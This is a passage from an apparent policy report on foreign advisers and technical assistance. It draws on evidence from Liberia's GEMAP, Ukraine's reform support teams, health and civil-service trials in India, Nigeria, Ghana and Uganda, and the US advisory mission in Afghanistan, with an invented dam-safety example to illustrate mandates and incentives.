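The controllers used their signature to change other financial practices. Cohen, Mohan and colleagues (2010) report in *Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* that controllers in the state-owned companies insisted on a voucher for each payment, so staff had to start keeping records. Once they had some control over spending, the controllers could draw up budgets and refuse payments that did not fit them. They also replaced cash salaries with cheques paid into bank accounts, which made it harder to skim wages or invent employees.

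Managers who profited from the lack of records would have had little reason to accept vouchers if an adviser without a veto had recommended them. Under GEMAP, they needed the controller's signature to pay anybody.

Cohen and colleagues report large improvements in the parts of government that GEMAP covered. Revenue rose 37 per cent in the first year after the finance ministry introduced bank payment slips, and officials began processing vouchers in days instead of weeks. Closer checks on fuel purchases saved an estimated $9.5 million in 2009. But the evaluators had no similar country without GEMAP for comparison, and Liberia also had a new president who publicly supported the programme. Some of the revenue increase would probably have happened anyway as the country recovered from the war.

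GEMAP's planners considered giving the adviser in the mines ministry a co-signature but decided against it, because the job was different from a financial controller's. The ministry still computerised its register of mining claims and improved its procedures for awarding concessions. The adviser said recent contracts were also on better terms for Liberia. So some reforms did not require the adviser to have a veto, at least where the president wanted the programme to succeed.

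The controllers handed their signing powers to Liberians in September and October 2009. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that controls weakened over the next six months. The new controllers were well qualified, but six months is a short time to test this, especially as the wider programme was still running.

After GEMAP ended, IBI, the main contractor, ran a $50 million follow-on programme from 2011 to 2016. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Veneers of governance* (2022) described a Liberia with greater state capacity, widespread corruption and no meaningful oversight. State-owned companies were still a major concern for President Joseph Boakai after he took office in 2024, according to *Liberia*, an allAfrica news report on their performance. Although these accounts do not isolate GEMAP's effect, they are consistent with a programme that improved administration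 but left too few people able to refuse a powerful official.

### When an outsider should do the work

All of these cases involved gap-filling, which is often what the host needs despite its bad name in development aid. If a country has no qualified air-traffic controllers, it makes sense to hire foreign ones while its own people train. In a court or a treasury, leaving a post empty may do more harm than filling it with a foreigner.

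Gap-filling is also reasonable for a task that nobody will need to repeat. Suppose an adviser can compile investment statistics in two weeks, or take six weeks to teach a colleague to do it. The extra four weeks are worthwhile if the ministry needs the figures every quarter, but not if it needs them only once.

Advisers end up gap-filling without anyone choosing it. In Laos, when Sunshine's team noticed that the investment committee lacked something, they would get a minister's approval, then make it and run it themselves. They compiled licensing statistics, published a journal and organised investment conferences in this way. The committee was pleased, but Sunshine doubted that its staff could keep up the work. For a set of policy guidelines, the team instead supplied a framework, and Lao officials wrote the content at a workshop. That took longer, but the officials could revise the guidelines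 themselves afterwards.

Sunshine also warns that gap-filling can leave an institution weaker. While outsiders use a new system, the permanent staff do not learn it and may forget the old one. Land found that when advisers had to both do the work and teach it, the work usually took priority over the teaching.

Training a successor will not help if the post is empty because the pay is too low. The successor will leave too, perhaps for a better-paid job with a donor. The provider then has to help with pay, accept a long stay, or recognise that the service may stop when the foreigner leaves.

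The Center for Global Development survey in four African countries gives some idea of what host officials think. Its respondents worked on planning, budgeting and programme monitoring in 40 government bodies. Outside experts (consultants and seconded staff) did routine work as well as special projects. In Ethiopia, about a quarter of units relied on them for routine work always or most of the time.

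Nearly half of the officials thought their own staff could do much of the experts' work, while only one in ten thought their staff could do none of it. In Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria, more than half of the respondents thought their staff could do most of the work, compared with fewer than 9 per cent in the Central African Republic, which was much more fragile.

This is some support for using gap-filling mainly in weak states, but the survey measured opinions, not the quality of the work or what happened after the experts left. Officials may want to protect their jobs, or may not know everything a consultant does. An official can also be right that colleagues have the skills for a task when none of them has the time. The survey did not separate consultants from seconded staff, and the contrast depends on a single fragile state, which differs from the other three countries in many ways.

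### Arguments over stronger powers

The case for giving an adviser power is that the work gets done. A ministry can leave a good report unread, but a foreign accountant general can close an account the same day. That speed matters most when delay is costly, as in Liberia, where managers were looting the companies that the government relied on for revenue.

Legitimacy is the most serious problem. Liberia's transitional government accepted foreign signatures because donors threatened to cut off aid, and the 1948 UN rules had warned against using technical assistance for political interference. Defenders of GEMAP can reply that corrupt officials had no right to the money either, and that the elected president later supported the programme. Later support is not the same as free consent, but it adds some legitimacy. Keeping the veto narrow also helps. Cohen and colleagues describe controllers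 refusing payments that broke the rules or exceeded the budget, which is easier to justify than letting a foreigner decide whether Liberia should buy buses or build a clinic.

Giving an adviser stronger powers can also make the host government dependent. While a foreigner holds a post, a local official cannot gain experience in it, and the government can put off the expense of recruiting one. But an adviser without powers can create dependence too, as Sunshine's experience shows, and GEMAP's foreign controllers did hand over their signing powers after a few years. A handover requires qualified people to take on the powers. Liberia found them for its state-owned companies, but the Solomon Islands had much less chance of doing so in 2007.

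A foreign adviser who can stop a payment is partly responsible if a hospital runs out of medicine as a result. Politicians may also blame the adviser for decisions they wanted anyway. Blaming the adviser can occasionally help an honest manager. In Liberia, a manager whom a minister pressed to pay a friend's invoice could answer that the controller would never sign it. But the excuse becomes a problem when managers stop taking responsibility for anything.

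Officials in the three countries Land studied generally preferred advisers who did not control money, and they thought combining control with teaching undermined both. GEMAP's controllers did both, training their counterparts on the job while approving their payments. Many Liberians did not see the on-the-job instruction as training, because they expected courses away from the office. Where the budget allows, it is probably better for one person to approve payments and another to teach.

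An adviser's veto seems easiest to defend when the host is losing money or lives quickly, the rules for refusal are clear and someone local can soon take over. Few advisory programmes meet all these conditions, so most would do better to give the adviser a weaker role with guaranteed access to the decision-maker. Foreign command of troops raises further problems, which belong with the military cases.

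### Writing the mandate

Most of the confusion in these cases was about matters the provider and host could have settled in writing before the adviser arrived. A mandate can be short, but it has to cover the points they are likely to disagree on.

The mandate should begin with a purpose that makes clear whether the adviser is there to do work or to help others do it. For the dam engineer, "strengthen dam safety" would be too vague. A better version would be "By 1 March, help the inspectorate to prepare emergency plans for its five most dangerous dams, and enable two of its staff to repeat the flood calculations." If the engineer is also filling a vacancy, the mandate should state this and name the person who will take over.

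The next part lists decision rights, stating for each important decision whether the adviser may recommend, veto or decide alone. The inspectorate might agree to consult the engineer before approving any rise in a reservoir's level, but leave the decision to the chief inspector. A veto needs more detail, including the permitted grounds for refusal and a time limit. Without a time limit, a ministry might be unable to pay its staff while an adviser who must co-sign payments is on leave.

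An adviser should have one reporting line for daily work. Land recommends that advisers answer unambiguously to the host, and the OPEX agreement required each government to name the authority to which an officer was responsible. Sunshine suggests that the host also sign the adviser's contract, even when a donor pays. If the donor needs reports, the mandate should specify what they will contain, and the host should receive copies, so that the adviser is not informing the donor under an unwritten arrangement.

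Access means the people, documents and places that the adviser may see without asking each time. Land found that advisers in Vietnam usually worked on technical questions with little or no access to policymakers, although the chief adviser on one economic programme had no difficulty reaching them. The engineer might need the dam operator's water-level records, the right to enter the site and a monthly meeting with the energy minister. If the host will not promise the meeting, the provider learns before sending the engineer that the advice may not reach the minister.

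The confidentiality clause must protect the host but still let the adviser raise an alarm. OPEX officers could not disclose unpublished information outside their duties without the government's permission, even after they left. Sunshine explains that such rules matter because donors, embassies and journalists all press advisers for inside information, and a minister who expects leaks will stop confiding in them. For the dam, the mandate could include an exception for immediate danger to life and say whom the engineer may warn. The parties could agree on that exception much more easily in the dry season than when the reservoir is full.

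A mandate also needs an escalation procedure for when the host ignores advice. The OPEX agreement provided for arbitration of disputes over an officer's conditions of service, but had no procedure for unanswered professional warnings. The engineer's mandate could require serious warnings to be in writing and give the chief inspector seven days to respond. If the inspector agreed but could not act, both would send the warning to the energy minister, who would have another seven days to accept it or give written reasons for refusing. After that, the provider could withdraw the engineer. This procedure would not force the minister to lower the water, but it would make it harder to leave the matter undecided and would create a record of who made the decision.

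Finally, the mandate needs an end date, and any special powers should end before the adviser leaves. In Liberia, the foreign controllers gave up their signing authority in autumn 2009, while GEMAP continued until August 2010. That left several months in which outsiders could check whether the Liberian controllers were still refusing improper payments. OPEX contracts allowed either the UN or the officer to end the appointment with one month's notice, which is sensible for any adviser whose host no longer considers their advice.

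## Giving counterparts a reason to use the advice

Even when the adviser has a good mandate, the counterpart has to decide whether using the advice is worth the trouble. That decision depends on whether the advice is right, but also on pay, promotion, workload, loyalty to superiors and the risk of blame.

A dam inspector who signs an order to lower a reservoir takes on weeks of extra work and angers both the power company and the energy minister, who controls the inspector's next promotion. If the order causes power cuts in the capital, everyone will know who signed it, but nobody will notice if it prevents a disaster. If the inspector does nothing, the dam will not fail in most years, and if it does fail, the minister and the operator will share the blame.

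Superiors can often punish officials without dismissing them. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives, a Ukrainian NGO, explains in *Implementation of the Public Sector Remuneration Reform* that under Ukraine's old pay system, base salaries made up only 39 to 49 per cent of civil servants' pay. Managers typically decided the bonuses and allowances, often according to how they felt about the employee. An official who displeased their manager could therefore lose a large part of a month's income.

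### Weighing a supplement against dismissal

Some invented figures show how an inspector could agree with the engineer and still do nothing. Suppose the inspector cares enough about the people downstream to give up $30,000 to see the water lowered. If the minister has only a 10 per cent chance of letting an order to lower it stand, signing the order is worth $3,000 to the inspector. Signing also brings a 20 per cent risk of dismissal, which would cost the inspector $24,000, because the job pays $200 a month more than the inspector could earn elsewhere and the inspector has ten years left to work. The expected loss from signing is 0.2 × $24,000, or $4,800, which is more than $3,000, so the inspector does not sign.

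If the minister could not overrule the inspectorate, signing would be worth the full $30,000, and the inspector would sign even though the risk would be the same. Lack of power reduces the expected benefit of acting without reducing the risk.

Now suppose the provider offers a salary supplement of $300 a month for two years, or $7,200 in all. For simplicity, any dismissal comes before the first payment.

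| Arrangement | Calculation | Net value of signing |
|---|---|---|
| No supplement | $3,000 − 0.2 × $24,000 | −$1,800 |
| Supplement whether or not the inspector signs | $3,000 − 0.2 × ($24,000 + $7,200) | −$3,240 |
| Supplement only for signing | $3,000 + 0.8 × $7,200 − 0.2 × $24,000 | +$3,960 |
| No supplement, but a senior sponsor cuts the risk of dismissal to 5 per cent | $3,000 − 0.05 × $24,000 | +$1,800 |

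An ordinary salary supplement makes the inspector more cautious, because the inspector would lose it if dismissed. Paying only for a signature would, in theory, encourage the inspector to sign, but the provider would be paying an official to make a particular decision, which the minister could fairly call a bribe. The minister would also probably still overrule the order. Protection from dismissal encourages the inspector to sign without either payment, if the provider can find someone able to give it.

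### The nurses of Udaipur

Incentives can also fail because the people who have to apply them don't want to. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a trial in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, where nurses ran small village health centres. A survey in 2002 and 2003 had found the centres closed 56 per cent of the time they should have been open, mostly because the nurse was absent. Seva Mandir, a local charity, had already halved teacher absence in its own schools by recording attendance and linking pay to it. It offered to help the government do something similar with nurses.

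Seva Mandir monitored attendance at 33 randomly chosen centres with a single nurse on Mondays, when the district required every nurse to be at her centre. Another 39 centres served as controls. It also monitored attendance three days a week at 16 centres with two nurses, but only for the nurse on a yearly contract, with 12 centres as controls. Nurses had to stamp a register three times a day, using a tamper-proof machine that printed the date and time.

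In February 2006 the district's chief medical officer announced the penalties. A nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and she would be suspended after a second such month. Nurses could claim "exempt days" for meetings, surveys or immunisation work. Their supervisors at larger health centres were supposed to check these claims before deducting pay.

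The researchers measured attendance separately, through unannounced visits. From May to October 2006, monitored nurses at single-nurse centres were present on 59 per cent of Mondays, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. From November to June, the figure was 43 per cent in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses' attendance had fallen to about 25 per cent, below the control group's. At the two-nurse centres, the scheme's effect lasted longer but had also disappeared by the end.

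The early Monday figures are imprecise, partly because visits to the control centres began only in September 2006. Over all days of the week, the early difference was 24 percentage points with a standard error of 9, so the scheme almost certainly had some effect at first.

The official records explain much of the decline. As nurses stopped coming, exempt days and reports of broken machines rose, while recorded absences did not. Some of the machines appeared to have been thrown at a wall. There were no more official meetings than before, but nurses reported more work in the field, where nobody could check on them. Supervisors either gave nurses these excuses or accepted ones the nurses invented, and very few nurses lost pay in the later months.

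Banerjee and colleagues think the supervisors' own incentives explain this. Health officials could hardly refuse an idea that came from the head of the district, but they also had to face the nurses' complaints. Generous exemptions pacified the nurses and kept the paperwork in order, so the district head had no grounds to discipline anyone. Patients did not object, since most had already turned to private doctors and traditional healers. The number of patients did not rise even while the nurses' attendance was better.

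The station chiefs in the Rajasthan police experiment also complied mainly on paper. Seva Mandir, by contrast, ran the schools where it recorded absences and wanted the teachers there. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network that ran the trial, concludes that giving supervisors any discretion quickly undermines such schemes. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one district. Without any discretion, a nurse who was really out vaccinating children would lose pay. Independent checks on a sample of the exempt days might have been enough, if somebody was willing to act on the results.

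A provider that rewards counterparts based on their superiors' reports should expect those reports to be generous. It needs to ask what the superiors gain by being strict.

### Supplements, allowances and the best staff

A salary supplement mainly pays for an official's time. An official with a second job may drop it and stay at the ministry all day. But the official may also put the provider's work ahead of the ministry's, and colleagues who are paid less for similar work have a reason to obstruct the provider's work.

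Providers can do more damage by hiring away a counterpart's good staff. If a dam inspectorate has four engineers who can model floods, two aid projects might each hire one at three times the salary. Both projects will report that they have excellent local staff, but the inspectorate will have lost half of its flood modellers and may well ask for another foreign adviser to replace them. Providers could limit this by agreeing on a common pay scale and by not recruiting from the units they advise.

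Some officials will attend almost any workshop because they receive travel and training allowances for going. The Center for Global Development describes government offices in low-income countries that regularly empty out because staff are at donor-funded workshops irrelevant to their jobs. If an inspector earns $500 a month and a workshop pays $50 a day on top of expenses, five days there are worth half a month's salary. Managers can also hand out places as favours. Holding sessions at the workplace and reimbursing only real costs would reduce attendance, but those who still came would probably want the training.

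### Reformers on donor pay in Ukraine

Ukraine had reformers in its ministries after the 2014 revolution but struggled to pay them. Some were businesspeople working as volunteers. Transparency International Ukraine's *A difficult way to simple victories* reports that the old civil-service law made it almost impossible to hire them, and that they would not accept low state pay permanently. They could not work unpaid indefinitely either, and when they left, the ministries were much as they had been before. According to Wolczuk and Žeruolis (2018), in *Rebuilding Ukraine*, informal teams of mid-level officials drove much of the reform from 2014 to 2017. Many of the teams had collapsed by the end of that period, because members could not live on state salaries or opponents had pushed them out.

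In 2016 donors began paying for reform support teams of Ukrainian professionals from outside the civil service, who worked temporarily in ministries. Recruiting outsiders meant the teams did not take staff from the ministries. Usov's *Ukraine launches Reform Support Teams* lists the first four ministries as finance, economic development, infrastructure and agriculture. The money came from a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), with contributions from the EU and twelve governments.

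Recruitment was fairly formal. FSR, the foundation that handled the contracts, asked applicants to the state road agency for an application form, a CV and a reference from a recent supervisor. Selected candidates took a written test in English and Ukrainian, and those shortlisted were interviewed. By early 2018 about 150 people were working inside state institutions, according to EBRD's *Ukraine reform support programme enters new phase*. FSR's own summary, *Public administration reform*, puts the total at more than 250 experts in seven ministries.

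The bank's independent evaluation department reviewed the teams in 2019. In *EBRD-Ukraine Stabilisation and Sustainable Growth Multi-Donor Account*, Mrinska describes their pay as "realistic" and reports that this and the members' fairly junior status limited resentment among permanent staff. However, the pay scales were too rigid to attract some specialists who had better offers, and engineers who spoke fluent English were hard to find.

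Mrinska interviewed nearly all the team leaders and most of their main partners in government, and found the team members skilled, motivated and quick. Ministries regarded them with "appreciation and disdain". Some teams had their ministry's full support, while others had political backing but worked against the wishes of the ministry's top officials. Most interviewees thought the teams had changed how permanent staff worked, though many interviewees had an interest in saying so.

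The teams' achievements were much harder to identify. One of the programme's official outcomes was that "all reform priority areas" were "progressing as planned". The teams' reports largely listed laws and regulations that the ministries were producing too. An earlier EU-funded evaluation, which Mrinska cites, concluded that counting such outputs could not show how well the teams performed, because so much depended on the power of individual politicians.

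Many members who left stayed in reform-related work in other public agencies, aid projects or parliament. Some became civil servants, and FSR reports that a few became directors or deputy ministers. But others failed civil service selection, and officials told Mrinska that those who passed often did not suit the department they joined.

Changes of government were a constant risk. Wolczuk and Žeruolis describe how the office coordinating Ukraine's integration with the EU lost staff after a change of government in 2016 and took 18 months to regain control of the process. In 2019 a new president and parliament took office, and the government merged several ministries. Mrinska thought that ministries still needed the programme's local teams, but that its group of senior foreign advisers could soon close because the new leaders were seeking strategic advice in other ways.

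At least two teams have lasted much longer. In 2025 the team at the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine helped to prepare for EU membership talks and write a public finance strategy for 2026 to 2030. The Ministry of Economy, Environment and Agriculture of Ukraine, formed by another merger, also has a team, whose members are still consultants and not government employees. It is impressive that both teams have lasted through a change of government and a full-scale war. But Mrinska had said the programme would ultimately succeed when ministries no longer needed temporary experts. The war has given ministries more to do, so the delay is not entirely the programme's fault.

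A related scheme tried to put reformers on the permanent staff of the civil service. The EU helped to fund higher pay for "reform posts", at about €1,000 a month for an expert and €2,000 for a department director. Some recruits were newcomers and others were existing civil servants. Wolczuk and Žeruolis thought concerns about a two-tier civil service were justified, but said nobody had found a better way to bring in committed reformers.

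Donors paid for the extra allowance until 2022, when it moved to the ministries' own payrolls. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives reports that the move increased tension over unequal pay and that most ministries eventually closed the directorates where these specialists worked. OECD's *The future of the public service in Ukraine* cites a finding that the allowances were fiscally unsustainable. Russia's full-scale invasion began less than two months after the transfer, so the scheme might have survived longer in peacetime.

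Ukraine has since tried to improve pay for the whole civil service. A law passed in March 2025 links salaries to the type of job and limits managers' discretion over bonuses. Under a trial version, half of civil servants reported a pay rise and 28 per cent reported a cut. If the law works as intended, officials will have less to fear from annoying a superior, which a supplement for a few favoured posts could not achieve.

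### Making it safer to act

Providers can also reduce a counterpart's risks, first by choosing someone with less to lose. In the earlier example, an inspector with only two years left to work would lose $4,800 if dismissed, not $24,000. The expected loss from signing would be $960, and the inspector would sign as long as the pension was safe. The drawback is that this inspector will soon retire. Providers may also be tempted to choose whoever is keenest or speaks the best English, but that person may have little standing among colleagues.

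Working with a team instead of one counterpart spreads the blame. If the inspectorate, the weather service and the civil defence office all sign the flood assessment, the minister cannot easily single out one person for punishment. The work is also less likely to stop when somebody leaves. But team members can each wait for someone else to act, so each task still needs a named person responsible for it.

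A senior sponsor can offer more direct protection, perhaps by telling the minister that the inspector is acting on instructions. The counterpart may become bolder, but will also seem to belong to the sponsor's faction, and could suffer when the sponsor leaves. A written instruction protects the counterpart better than a private promise. The sponsor also has to know what is happening at lower levels, which the head of Udaipur district apparently did not.

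Public credit costs almost nothing and can help a counterpart get promoted. But it encourages visible work, so a counterpart may spend more time on the launch of a dam-safety plan than on checking the dams. Praise from a foreign embassy can also make an official look like a foreigner's agent, so the adviser should ask the official first. A letter to the official's superior may do more good than a press release. Letting a minister take the credit can also help, though political leaders have their own incentives.

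Finally, the host can help choose the adviser. Officials who picked an engineer themselves will find it awkward to ignore the engineer's report. Danida cites an evaluation of British aid which found that assistance was more effective when donor and government chose the contractor together after thorough interviews. Interested governments are probably more willing to spend days interviewing, so joint selection may partly reflect commitment rather than create it. Land adds that hosts should know what each adviser costs and what else the money could buy.

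A host left to choose alone might pick a friend, or someone who will never say anything unwelcome. The provider can reduce this risk by drawing up a shortlist of competent people and letting the host choose from it. For the dam, the selection panel should include one of the energy minister's technical staff as well as the chief inspector, so that someone close to the minister has a reason to want the engineer to succeed.

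## Training counterparts and preparing advisers

Providers like training because it is easy to arrange, rarely offends anyone, and gives them attendance figures to report. How much it helps a counterpart who lacks power depends on what the counterpart gets from it.

Training can teach people skills, such as calculating the size of a flood. It can also give a team shared habits, which in the dam inspectorate might include reading the seepage gauges every week and reporting any sudden rise the same day, whoever is on duty. It can help a counterpart gain standing too, meaning that superiors will listen when that person argues with them. But a course that teaches the inspector to make a two-minute case for lowering the reservoir cannot make the minister receptive.

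Skill and shared habits can help a team that already controls its work, even if its formal power doesn't change. When someone else controls the work, the counterpart needs standing with that person. Such standing is harder to teach because it depends partly on someone who is not on the course.

Officials' knowledge of even simple facts depends on the organisation they work in. Rogger and Somani (2018), in *Hierarchy and Information*, checked public officials' beliefs against objective data and found that 49 per cent of officials were wrong by at least half of the true figure. Briefings reduced these errors by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest relative to the variation among officials. The effect varied with the incentives in each organisation, presumably because officials have little reason to remember figures that their superiors never use.

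### Better-run clinics in Nigeria

Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Management, Supervision, and Healthcare*, tested whether advice could improve management at 80 public clinics in six Nigerian states. The federal health ministry hired SafeCare, an agency that sets quality standards for clinics in poorer countries, to give the advice.

The researchers randomly chose 24 clinics for a light version of the programme. Representatives of these clinics attended a general training session, and SafeCare assessed each clinic and left a brief report on what to improve. Another 24 clinics received the same help plus a detailed improvement plan and nine months of support in carrying it out, with regular visits to check progress and set new goals. The remaining 32 clinics served as controls.

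The light version had no consistent effect. The full version had large and statistically significant effects on several practices that the staff controlled. These included one-off tasks, such as putting up posters about hand-washing or marking the waste bins, and continuing work, such as always having hand-washing supplies in the consulting room. Toilets and waiting rooms were also cleaner. But its effects on things that were mainly the federal government's responsibility, such as a steady electricity supply, were small and statistically insignificant.

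So explaining good practice was not enough, even when the practice cost no more than a poster. The trial cannot show whether the staff needed coaching or only follow-up visits to check on them, because the full version always included both.

When the researchers returned a year after the support ended, almost all the gains had disappeared. Staff turnover had been extremely high, so many of the people SafeCare had coached had probably left. Those who stayed may have gone back to their old ways once the visits stopped. *Management, Supervision, and Health Care* (Dunsch, Evans and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that lasting improvement requires sustained supervision. That is plausible, but the researchers could not test it because no clinic in the trial had more than nine months of support.

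The two explanations call for different remedies. If turnover was the cause, the clinics needed a way to train newcomers, such as a short induction that their own staff could run. If the staff had depended on the visits, the host needed a supervisor who would continue them after SafeCare left. Local supervision can also lapse easily, as it did with the nurses in Udaipur.

### Junior officials and their directors in Ghana

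An experiment in Ghana's civil service tested whether training can help junior people speak up. *Training for Productivity* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams 2017), a registration of the trial, describes a two-week course that officials must take to qualify for promotion. The researchers added three two-hour sessions for a random half of the participants. These officials practised diagnosing a problem in their own unit and planning a solution, and they role-played how colleagues might respond. The other half took the existing sessions, which senior officials had criticised as too theoretical.

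The researchers also tested a team version of the training. They picked some participants at random, and a few weeks later each one's whole division, from the most senior member to the most junior, attended a day of training on the same themes. The team version seemed likely to work better, since an official who returns from a course alone has to persuade the rest of the division.

The individual version of the training did better than the team version. *Can training improve organisational culture?* (Azulai, Rasul and colleagues) found improvements in workplace culture and performance 6 to 18 months after the training, all of them due to the individual version. A later paper on the experiment, *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies* (Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues, 2025), describes the team version slightly more favourably, as less effective than the individual one. It reports that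 the individual training made officials more likely to raise and discuss new ideas, and that this improved administration and public services. Rogger (2025), one of the researchers, adds in *Evidence to Build Leaders and Coalitions for Reforms* that a single trained official improved the climate and output of the whole division.

For *Innovation, Voice and Hierarchy in the Public Sector*, Williams and Yecalo-Tecle (2019) interviewed 51 officials in nine ministries. Almost all had ideas for improving their work but had kept most of them to themselves, usually because superiors reacted badly. One director had warned staff never to speak out in meetings.

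Williams and Yecalo-Tecle conclude that directors were hostile to juniors' suggestions because they saw them as a threat to their status. Self-interest does not seem to explain the hostility, since promotion went largely by seniority, so a bright junior could hardly overtake a director, and few of the ideas threatened anyone's income or broke any rules. Their conclusion relies heavily on what subordinates thought of their bosses, though some of the bosses agreed.

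Putting the director in the room gave the staff a reason to stay quiet. Participants had to write action plans, and Fornasari and colleagues collected 650 from individuals and 94 from divisions. About 30 per cent of the divisions' plans proposed getting more resources, compared with 20 per cent of the individual plans. Meetings within the division, where staff could have discussed how they worked together, appeared in 32 per cent of the divisions' plans and 46 per cent of the individual plans. They found that divisions tended to propose expensive changes to the whole civil service, which no division could make by itself.

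Much of what officials proposed needed little authority. In 44 per cent of cases, they proposed starting to do something that existed on paper but not in practice, such as filing documents where people could find them. One officer suggested sending out all the reporting deadlines at the start of the year, so that staff could chase late reports informally without getting a superior to sign a formal letter each time. Ideas like this probably explain how the training could work without any change in who held power. But some officials who had trained individually struggled to carry out their plans because their teams had not agreed to them.

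Officials also relied on people with more influence to advance their ideas. Some led a superior to believe that an idea was the superior's own. Another official was waiting for a foreign donor to suggest the data science project he or she had in mind, because ideas from outside were taken more seriously. An adviser can help by raising a counterpart's idea with the director. If the counterpart is willing, the adviser should also say whose idea it is, or the director may learn to listen to foreigners rather than to the counterpart.

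The Center for Global Development counts the Ghana trial as some of the strongest evidence that technical assistance works, but expects most gains from training and advice to be small. Small gains can still be worthwhile. If an adviser made a ministry that spends $100 million a year 5 per cent more productive, probably nobody there would notice, but the improvement would be worth $5 million.

### Ugandan politicians who had the mandate

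The trainees in Uganda had more formal power than those in Ghana. Local politicians there have a mandate to oversee the officials who run public services but often lack the tools to do so, according to *Budget Transparency and Political Oversight in Uganda*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority but little real authority.

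Raffler (2022), in *Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?*, reports an experiment conducted with the Ugandan government in 260 local governments. It involved about 2,800 officials, according to *Eyes On, Hands Off*, an earlier version of the paper. Politicians received training on their mandate and rights, along with detailed figures on local budgets. In some areas, their political opponents could receive the same training and figures, in the hope that competition would motivate the incumbents, but this made no further difference.

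The training led politicians to monitor officials more closely, and services improved, but only in areas where the local leadership was not aligned with the ruling party. Raffler explains that politicians in ruling-party areas were afraid of uncovering mismanaged funds. Raffler could not assign party control at random, so the two kinds of area may have differed in other ways that affected the results. But the explanation is believable, and more training would not remove politicians' fear of what they might find.

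After what happened in Ghana, it seems wise for providers who train a counterpart's superiors to teach them separately from their staff. Williams and Yecalo-Tecle suggest that a course aimed at supervisors' attitudes might have usefully supplemented the Ghanaian training, or even replaced it at lower cost, but the trial did not include one. At the dam, if the energy minister's staff don't understand the warnings, a morning spent teaching them to read a flood forecast could help the inspector. The provider should first find out whether the minister has a reason to avoid hearing the warnings.

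### How the United States chose its advisers in Afghanistan

Advisers need preparation too, because knowing how to do a job doesn't mean being able to teach it. *Country perspectives on improving technical assistance in the health sector* (Kanagat, Chauffour and colleagues, 2021) analysed 68 interviews with funders, providers and users of such assistance in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. Interviewees' main complaints included poor transfer of skills to government staff.

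The American effort in Afghanistan, which ended when the Afghan government collapsed in 2021, needed far more advisers than the United States had. *Staffing the Mission* (2024) describes how the US government recruited, trained and replaced its staff there. The report comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress created to oversee the spending.

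The Defense Department took over Afghan police training from the State Department in 2005, although it had no doctrine for rebuilding a foreign civilian police force. In 2009 the military calculated that it needed 635 police mentoring teams but had enough people for 90, and many of those teams were short-staffed. Commanders broke up other units to find mentors. Some soldiers did not learn that they would be advising police until they arrived in Afghanistan, and a few turned to television shows such as *Cops* and *NCIS* to learn basic police methods.

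Advisers to the defence and interior ministries were often no better prepared. Their training before departure focused on surviving combat, and many received only a half-day course once in Afghanistan. At one of these courses, only 5 of the 26 new arrivals had previously trained at an adviser centre. In 2017, the defense secretary, James Mattis, told the armed services to send more trained advisers because many were still arriving with no adviser training.

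Two programmes tried to prepare advisers better. From 2010, the Ministry of Defense Advisors programme sent civilian experts who had extensive training and served longer tours, but they never made up more than 15 per cent of the advisory mission. The Defense Department had started Afghanistan/Pakistan Hands in 2009. Its members received 16 weeks of language lessons and two weeks on the region and its culture before they first deployed, but no training in how to advise. They served three one-year tours in a row, the middle one in the United States. Many were sent to ministries to advise on subjects in which they had no education or experience, and former members told SIGAR that the selection process did not look for people with the right temperament. The job also rarely helped anyone's career, which gave able officers a reason to avoid it.

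Even experts could misjudge what their counterparts needed. American advisers tried to give the Afghan defence ministry a budgeting system modelled on the Pentagon's, which handles more than half a trillion dollars, although the ministry's budget was about the size of a big-city school district's. The US government had selected agricultural specialists for their technical knowledge, but they reported that communication and networking were more useful.

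A provider could test for teaching ability before hiring. For example, each candidate for the dam post could spend an hour teaching a simple flood calculation, through an interpreter, to someone who has never done one. The panel would check whether the pupil could repeat it without help. This would take little time and might rule out some excellent engineers who teach poorly.

Ryan Crocker, who twice led the American embassy in Kabul, put language "first, second, and third" on the list of training priorities. But language takes months to learn, and a provider may not know in time where its advisers will go. Some Americans in Afghanistan learned the wrong one of its two official languages for the area where they worked. Another former ambassador, Ronald Neumann, told SIGAR that advisers who won't learn the language must at least learn to work through interpreters. One military adviser could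 remember only one training session on this. SIGAR recommends this training for everyone who deals directly with host officials, partly because interpreters may have their own agendas. Practice with an interpreter and a list of technical terms would probably be enough for the dam engineer, who would stay only a season, but a resident adviser who hopes to follow what officials say to each other needs to know the language.

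### Short tours

Most American postings in Afghanistan lasted less than a year. Between 2003 and 2009, eight different Army National Guard units took charge of training the Afghan army, and each had to start again with its Afghan counterparts. New advisers generally needed several months to gain an officer's trust, which left perhaps six to nine months of useful work. Many contradicted their predecessors' advice. Afghan officers grew so tired of this that the coalition had a term for it, "mentor fatigue". According to Neumann, Afghans never knew which priorities to commit to, because the foreigners kept changing them.

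The Americans also lost track of their own decisions. In 2013 new staff at the command responsible for developing the Afghan forces asked for $195.2 million to buy specialised cargo trucks. They did not know that Washington had already approved their predecessors' identical request, and they bought the trucks again, although the Afghan government did not need them.

SIGAR doubts that longer tours would have solved the problem. Marc Grossman, a former special representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan, pointed out that most embassy staff could hardly leave the compound, so more time there would not have helped them get to know Afghans. NATO's headquarters in Kabul had a few civilian advisers with seven or more years in the country, but the analyst Jonathan Schroden recalled that nobody listened to them. They had learned how hard everything was, and newcomers with a year or two to show progress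 thought them obstructive. Neumann expected longer tours to bring more continuity to the American plan, but added that whether the plan was right was a separate question.

SIGAR drew on interviews, audits and earlier reports and did not compare similar advisers on long and short tours, so nobody can say how much extra time would have achieved. But building trust takes several months, which is a large part of a one-year posting. Two years is probably much better than one for an adviser who can meet counterparts freely and whose own organisation will listen, but the second year may add little for an adviser confined behind a blast wall.

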